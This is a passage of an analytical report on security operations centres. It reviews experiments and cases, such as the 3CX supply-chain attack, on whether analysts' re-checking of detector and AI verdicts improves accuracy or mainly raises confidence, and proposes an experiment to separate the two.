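Many people in security believe that frequent false alarms make analysts less accurate. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested this with 51 people, recruited mainly through a university. Each participant judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two distant cities within a few hours. A playbook listed typical travel times and explained how to recognise harmless cases, such as a login through a VPN, which hides the user's location.

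Half of the 50 alarms were false for one group, and 43 (86%) were false for the other. Nobody told the participants which group they were in or whether their answers were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

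Layman and Roden conclude that analysts would be much more accurate if only half of their alarms were false. But the share of escalated alarms that were real fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second mostly because the second group had more false alarms to judge. The averages imply that the first group cleared about 72% of its false alarms and the second about 77%, so the second group was no worse at recognising them. If it had made errors at the first group's rates, only about 31% of its escalated alarms would have been real.

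The difference in time is harder to dismiss. Participants with more false alarms took 21 seconds per alarm, compared with 16 in the other group. They may have checked more carefully, or seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. False alarms may also take longer to judge, but the researchers did not test this separately.

Layman and Roden cite a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues that tested skill more fairly, by having both groups judge the same new set of alarms after training. One group had trained on alarms of which 52% were real, and the other on alarms of which only 12% were. The first group found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. An analyst who spends months clearing harmless alerts may therefore become worse at recognising a real one, which would help explain why the junior analysts at the commercial SOC had more trouble with attacks.

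Giving analysts more time for each item may not help much. In *Junk code*, an online experiment, practitioners from companies and universities looked for instructions that attackers insert into a program to evade detection without changing what the program does. Participants mostly spotted these instructions early, and extra time brought little improvement. Experience in software development helped, but experience in cybersecurity made surprisingly little difference. *Can You See It?* (Soi, Regano and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be an early stage of the same study, an anonymous survey of about 100 people based on short pieces of Java code.

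Five more minutes with the same code gave these participants no new evidence, whereas an analyst re-checking a verdict can use extra time to open another tool. The firewall log, for example, might show that the program has contacted an attacker's server. So the result is a reason to doubt the value of rereading a sandbox report, but we can infer little from it about checking a different source.

### The verdicts that nobody re-checks

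In the experiments with alerts, people judged items that a detector had already flagged. SOC analysts likewise re-check files that a model labels malicious, but seldom those it labels harmless. Re-checking can therefore remove false positives, but it rarely finds false negatives.

In the earlier example, the detector passes 98,906 files, five of which are malicious. Even a perfect check of the flagged files would miss all five. An analyst who checked passed files at random would find about one malicious file in every 20,000. At 15 minutes per file, finding one would take about 5,000 hours.

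Analysts find some missed attacks by accident or by searching for them. In the invented PDF converter case, a log search for one suspicious domain led to an infected laptop that had raised no alert. Tier 3 analysts also hunt for attackers that no tool has flagged. But a log search finds only attacks connected to something the analyst already knows about, and a hunter has to think of the right place to look.

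When Tier 1 analysts check a harmless alert and escalate it by mistake, Tier 2 looks at it again and can correct the error, but a real attack that Tier 1 dismisses may get no second look. The instructions for an AI reviewer in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* set a high bar for dismissals because a closed alert may get no further human review.

Analysts are therefore more likely to hear about their needless escalations than about the attacks they dismissed. To correct this, a SOC could give a sample of dismissed alerts to a second analyst, or plant attacks as Rosso and colleagues did.

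Correcting false positives can cause detection rules to miss attacks. When a rule keeps flagging the same harmless activity, engineers often add an exception to stop the alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If an attacker's activity fits an exception, the rule raises no alert and the analyst has nothing to re-check.

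### An overturned alarm with a known outcome

The best way to measure wrong dismissals would be to follow a large set of overturned alerts and see which ones turned out to be attacks, but nobody seems to have published such data. At the university SOC with the AI agent, analysts overruled seven "malicious" verdicts, but no independent investigator re-examined those tickets. Single cases usually become public because the dismissal went badly, so they can't show how often analysts wrongly dismiss alerts.

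One such case involved 3CX, a maker of telephone software. The company had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action* (Dissent, 2023). In March 2023, its desktop app contained malicious code that attackers had hidden there. On March 22, the security company SentinelOne saw a surge in detections based on the app's behaviour, according to Splunk's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*.

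3CX re-checked the verdict by looking its app up on VirusTotal, which "gave our app the all clear", its chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register. The company therefore considered the alert a false positive, and a second lookup a few days later gave the same result, as Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reports. On March 29, another security company, CrowdStrike, observed the app contacting the attackers' servers. The malware collected system information and login details stored in browsers, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, an advisory from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

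The VirusTotal lookup was a poor test of this verdict. SentinelOne had flagged the app's behaviour, whereas VirusTotal mainly collects other vendors' labels for a file. This file also carried a legitimate developer's signature. Repeating the lookup added very little. Searching network logs for unfamiliar addresses the app had contacted would have tested the suspicious behaviour more directly.

A false alarm was still plausible. Galea said such alerts were not unusual for internet telephone apps. Ullrich points out that Microsoft's security software wrongly labelled many links to Zoom meetings as malicious that same week.

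### When imperfect checking is worthwhile

*Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator* (Sommestad and Hunstad, 2013) provides the most direct evidence that re-checking works. The researchers attacked five computer networks over four days and compared an intrusion detection system's alarms with what a system administrator reported after reviewing them. The administrator significantly increased the share of alarms that corresponded to attacks without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack, although a small experiment could easily miss a modest reduction.

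Results from the other experiments are less reassuring:

| Source | Harmless alerts cleared | Real alerts wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Kersten and colleagues, usual practice | 95% | 34% |
| Kersten and colleagues, four-step procedure | 95% | 11% |
| Moosmann and colleagues | 85% | 17% |
| Layman and Roden, 50% false alarms | About 72% | 22% |
| Layman and Roden, 86% false alarms | About 77% | 31% |
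| *SIR-Bench*, typical Tier 2 analysts | 70–80% | 10–15% |

The last row is the weakest evidence, because *SIR-Bench* attributes these figures only to unspecified "SOC operational data". The 95% in the first two rows may be too high for files that a machine-learning model has flagged. Many alerts in the experiment behind those rows concerned network scans, which an analyst can often dismiss after seeing that the target never answered. Harmless programs are harder to clear, and even experts misjudged about a quarter of them in the online game with sandbox reports.

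Whether this performance is good enough depends on what the SOC would do without the checks. If the usual-practice rates in the first row also held for the 1,094 flagged files, the analysts would clear about 945 of the 999 harmless files but also dismiss about 32 of the 95 malicious ones. Of the remaining files, 54% would be malicious, compared with 8.7% before the check.

If the SOC would otherwise ignore the alerts, as happened at Target, re-checking gives it the chance to stop 63 attacks. If it would otherwise isolate every flagged computer, re-checking lets 32 attacks through but avoids 945 needless isolations. Leaving aside the analysts' time, re-checking is then worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 29 needless isolations. With the four-step procedure, the analysts would miss about 11 attacks, and that threshold would rise to about 88 needless isolations.

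At the earlier costs of $5,000 for a missed attack and $500 for a needless isolation, a ratio of ten to one, even the analysts without the procedure would be well worth having. At the 500-to-one ratio that Ulvila and Gaffney used, neither group would be accurate enough for the SOC to rely on its dismissals.

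## Does re-checking mainly restore confidence?

Analysts overturn many of a detector's false alarms, but the lookups may not be the reason. Some analysts may already doubt a verdict and overturn it without opening another tool, while others may open one only to feel comfortable acting on a verdict they already believe. Laboratory experiments suggest that a reliable check improves people's decisions and also makes them more willing to respond to alarms. But in similar experiments, some people opened evidence that contradicted a wrong recommendation and still followed the recommendation. Studies of security analysts have not settled whether re-checking in a SOC does more to improve decisions or to restore confidence, because they mostly measure trust without measuring whether it was justified.

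### What would count against the claim

The claim is that re-checking makes analysts more willing to act without changing what they conclude or how often they are right. Testing this requires measuring three things for the same alert: whether the analyst thinks the file is malicious, whether that judgement is correct, and how ready the analyst is to act. The claim holds for a particular check if only readiness to act changes. It fails if analysts who have the check get more cases right than analysts who don't.

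The most useful cases for testing whether re-checking does more than restore confidence are those in which the model's first verdict was wrong. Suppose instead that a model correctly flags ten malicious files, the analyst believes all ten verdicts, and a sandbox run confirms each one. The analyst's judgement doesn't change, so the sandbox seems to have provided only reassurance, but it might well have exposed a mistake if the model had made one.

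### Alarms that people could check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) provide the most direct evidence in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. They ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system assessed containers of the finished product. The students had five seconds to decide whether to send a container back, while also ordering chemicals. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty, and they told the students what to expect.

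In the first experiment, students could not check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them. In the second, 80 other students could open an image of the container that always showed its true condition. This took about eight seconds, and they could not work on their orders during that time. When only 10% or 30% of the alarms were real, students checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%.

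Their decisions also became more accurate. Without a check, a student had no way to tell a real alarm from a false one, so the best strategy was to treat them all alike. The middle column gives the accuracy of that strategy:

| Share of alarms that were real | Best expected accuracy without a check | Students' accuracy with the check available |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
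| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

The claim fails for this check, except in the last row, where students acted on most alarms without checking and did slightly worse than if they had acted on every alarm.

The students also seem to have wanted reassurance. They checked far more often when alarms were right 10% of the time than when alarms were right 90% of the time, even though both rates leave the same uncertainty and they lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake. Most checks at the 10% rate only confirmed that the alarm was false, but some caught real faults. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to accept a mistake made by obeying an alarm than one made by ignoring it. An analyst who is about to close an alert may likewise want a lookup more than one who is about to escalate, even if both are equally sure.

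The habit reduced the number of orders students completed. When half of the alarms or fewer were real, students who could check them completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced its use only a little, but adding a third task had a larger effect. When 10% of alarms were real, three of 12 students went back to ignoring more than 90% of all alarms, although they could still check them. The extra work also made students less likely to check containers that the system had passed. When 7% of those containers were faulty, students checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

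Alert triage resembles this task in that many alarms are false, other work is waiting and each check takes time. The main difference is that the students' check was never wrong, while a multi-scanner lookup may repeat the detector's mistakes. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check must remove to have these effects. The experiments are good evidence that people use accurate information when they can get it quickly, but not that a SOC's tools provide it.

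### Evidence that people opened but did not use

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how people respond when an automated aid is wrong and they can find the evidence against it in a few clicks. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, 42 of them received an automatic diagnosis, and the other 14 had to find the fault themselves. Students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, and their training had warned them to.

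The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid identified that fault correctly. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. Students who noticed the mistake had spent longer than usual on each reading, whereas those who missed it had kept to their usual pace.

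The second experiment, with 88 students, looked for the reason. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much lower.
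- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

Automation bias means following automated advice without properly considering the evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not consult contrary evidence they could easily get, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and disregard it. The first six students fit the weak form and the last one the strong form. The other four fit neither, because they consulted the evidence without taking it in.

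Those four matter most for re-checking because a record of their clicks would look like a complete check. An analyst who opens a VirusTotal page, glances at it and pastes it into the report leaves the same record as one who reads the page first. If the analyst also feels surer afterwards, the lookup has increased their confidence without providing any information.

Having already seen the aid make a mistake helped students reject the wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen a mistake followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students' trust fell after an early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They did not check less as their trust returned, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no early mistake. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor measure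 of how carefully they were checking.

These were students who used the system for a few hours, so professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their own work. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that experts as well as novices fail to monitor automation properly when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

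Bono's phishing trial is closer to real SOC work than the student experiments are. All the analysts could open the same evidence, including the text of the email and screenshots of the pages its links led to. Having this evidence available did not protect those who saw the agent's false "harmless" verdict, who missed the malicious email much more often than the control group. The two groups also saw the emails in different orders, so the verdict may not explain the whole gap.

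Effort probably matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

### Trust and accuracy in security studies

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). Participants were willing to accept an AI's output even when its accuracy was lower, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. We would expect this if explanations mainly made people comfortable. But participants gave opinions on example dashboards and explanations and did not judge alerts with known answers, so the study cannot show whether their trust would have led them to wrong decisions.

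The paper also proposes software that adapts explanations to the analyst's role, and reports a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts. Average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and "trust accuracy" rose from 64% to 82%. Rastogi and colleagues do not say how many analysts took part. Their trust measure is also problematic because it records how often an analyst's trust matched the model's confidence. An analyst who completely trusts a model that is 95% confident and wrong would get a good score.

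Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, watched people triage a series of alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Some participants took less and less time to accept its recommendations. Others, who met a misleading recommendation early, kept verifying by hand even after the tool improved. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the tool worded them assertively, although the wording was unrelated to whether a recommendation was right.

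The paper does not give the number of participants or the size of these effects, and not all participants were SOC analysts. It also reports that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have encountered an early error. Perhaps only some noticed it. The simulation had no external intelligence feeds, so participants could not do some of the re-checking that analysts normally do.

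One study did report trust and accuracy together. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge 16 simulated alerts each, with four kinds of explanation for the AI's recommendation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Trust (0–100) | Judgements changed after reading it | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
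| Confidence display | 65% | 54 | 12% | 18.4 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 63 | 18% | 16.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 71 | 19% | 21.2 |
| Confidence display with an optional reason | 82% | 78 | 23% | 19.1 |

Trust and accuracy rose together, which counts against the idea that explanations only reassure. But the results do not separate alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. If the AI was usually right, an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with it would also have raised their accuracy. The written reasons did seem to have that effect on novices, who sometimes accepted them uncritically. The sample is also small, with 96 decisions for each kind of explanation, so the gap between 65% and 82% is about 16 decisions. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

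### Why a familiar tool may be more convincing

None of these studies compared a feature-based explanation with a VirusTotal lookup on the same alert. They do suggest some reasons why analysts might prefer the lookup, which would fit with the unopened explanations at Sandia.

Analysts have had time to learn how a familiar tool fails. Somebody who has used VirusTotal for years may know that a single detection from an obscure engine means little and that compressed installers attract false positives. Analysts have no such experience with a chart showing that "file randomness" added 0.3 to a model's score. One analyst told Rastogi and colleagues that extra information would be useful even if it was right only 60% of the time, because users would learn from experience when to believe it. The life-support experiments partly support this, since students who had seen the aid fail once were much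 better at catching its next mistake.

A familiar tool also tends to return something an analyst can inspect. The analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted to see known malicious domains, related incidents and what was normal for the organisation. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during triage. An analyst can look up a domain in the firewall log but has little way to check a feature weight. This difference may affect accuracy as well as comfort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely too much on AI, but reduced this overreliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone.

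Colleagues also have to accept the evidence. Senior analysts in the interviews wanted explanations that others could trace and reproduce, because alerts can end up in compliance files, management briefings or legal reports. A feature chart may be impossible to reproduce after the vendor updates the model, unless somebody recorded the version. A dated screenshot avoids this problem, and screenshots apparently helped persuade analysts at the university SOC to use the AI agent.

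A familiar tool is therefore persuasive whether or not it is right in a given case. 3CX, for example, looked up its app twice and felt safe both times. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a finding by Budescu and Rantilla that people become more confident when they have ample information from several sources. A VirusTotal page looks like information from 70 sources even if the engines that flagged the file are all related. Knowing a tool's weaknesses helps only if the analyst thinks of them at the time.

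### Warranted and unwarranted confidence

Analysts are justified in feeling more confident after a re-check if its result would have been less likely had the verdict been wrong. The less likely the result would have been, the more their confidence should rise. In the earlier example, a second flag raised the chance that a file was malicious to 81% if the check was independent, but only to 18% if it shared many of the detector's errors. An analyst who feels about 80% sure in both cases is right in the first but badly overconfident in the second.

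Even an independent check does not justify more confidence if the analyst has not taken in the result. The students who misremembered the nitrogen flow had consulted accurate readings, but they based their confidence in the diagnosis on a number that had never appeared on the screen.

A SOC could measure this over many alerts. Suppose that before a lookup, analysts are on average 60% sure of their judgements and right 60% of the time. Afterwards they are 85% sure and right 70% of the time. Their confidence has risen by 25 points but their accuracy by only 10, so 15 points of the added confidence are unwarranted. The lookup has improved their judgements but left them overconfident, so they may skip a further check that they need.

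Even unwarranted confidence may be useful if it gets a hesitant analyst to act on a real attack. If a lookup that added no information had persuaded someone at Target to respond to the alarm, it could have prevented a great deal of damage. The earlier argument for skipping a check that cannot change the decision assumes that analysts act whenever the probability of an attack is high enough, but real analysts may still hesitate.

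The objection is sound but incomplete, because reassurance also makes analysts more willing to act on false alarms. Of the 1,094 flagged files discussed earlier, 95 are malicious. Suppose that analysts isolate the computer in 30% of cases, and that an uninformative lookup raises this to 60% for malicious and harmless files alike. They would then stop about 28 more attacks but also needlessly isolate about 300 more computers. At $5,000 per missed attack and $500 per needless isolation, this would save about $142,000 and cost about $150,000. If half of the flagged files were malicious, the same increase would save ten times as much as it cost.

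So reassurance is worthwhile only where acting on every such alert would also be worthwhile. In that case, the SOC could save the lookup time by telling analysts to isolate first and investigate afterwards. Some organisations won't accept such a rule. For them, a quick lookup that prompts analysts to act may be better than nothing, provided nobody later counts it as a second piece of evidence.

### An experiment to separate the two functions

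Existing studies contain most of the parts of a good test. Bono recruited professional analysts and planted wrong verdicts among real emails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had participants identify an aircraft, showed them a recommendation that was sometimes wrong, and recorded whether they changed their answer.

To test SOC tools, researchers could build some of the malicious files themselves and get the harmless ones from the developers, so that the right answers don't depend on the tools. Most of the model's verdicts would be correct, but some would be planted errors in both directions. For each file, the experiment would then run as follows:

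1. The analyst sees the alert and the model's verdict, says how likely the file is to be malicious, and chooses a provisional action.
2. The software randomly gives the analyst access to one check, or to none. The options are a multi-scanner lookup, a sandbox run, a log query, a threat-intelligence search and a feature-based explanation.
3. The analyst gives a new probability and a final action, while the software records the time and which results the analyst opened.
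4. On some files, the software then hides the results and asks what they were, to identify analysts who looked without taking anything in.

Another option is a placebo lookup that shows real results, but only from engines related to the detector. It would look like a second opinion but add almost no information. Analysts without a check should get the same amount of time, since extra thought alone might improve their decisions.

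The two functions predict different results:

| Measurement | If the check corrects errors | If it only reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a correct verdict | Rises | Rises |
| Confidence in a wrong verdict | Falls | Rises |
| Wrong verdicts that analysts overturn | More than without the check | No more than without it |
| Isolations of computers | More for malicious files, fewer for harmless ones | More for both |
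| Comparison with the placebo | Better decisions | About the same decisions |

A real check would probably do some of both. The placebo would help estimate how much of the extra confidence comes simply from the act of looking something up.

Asking for a provisional decision could distort the results. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Committing to an answer before a check might also change how analysts use the check. Some analysts should give only a final answer so the researchers can measure this effect. The order of the planted errors should also be random, because one obvious mistake by the model could make an analyst more careful for the rest of the session.

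The experiment would have to be fairly large. If analysts accept 50% of wrong verdicts without a check and 35% with one, researchers would need about 170 wrong verdicts per option to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With seven options, including the placebo and no check, and five planted wrong verdicts per analyst, that requires about 240 analysts. The number would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Comparing only a multi-scanner lookup with no check would require about 70 analysts.
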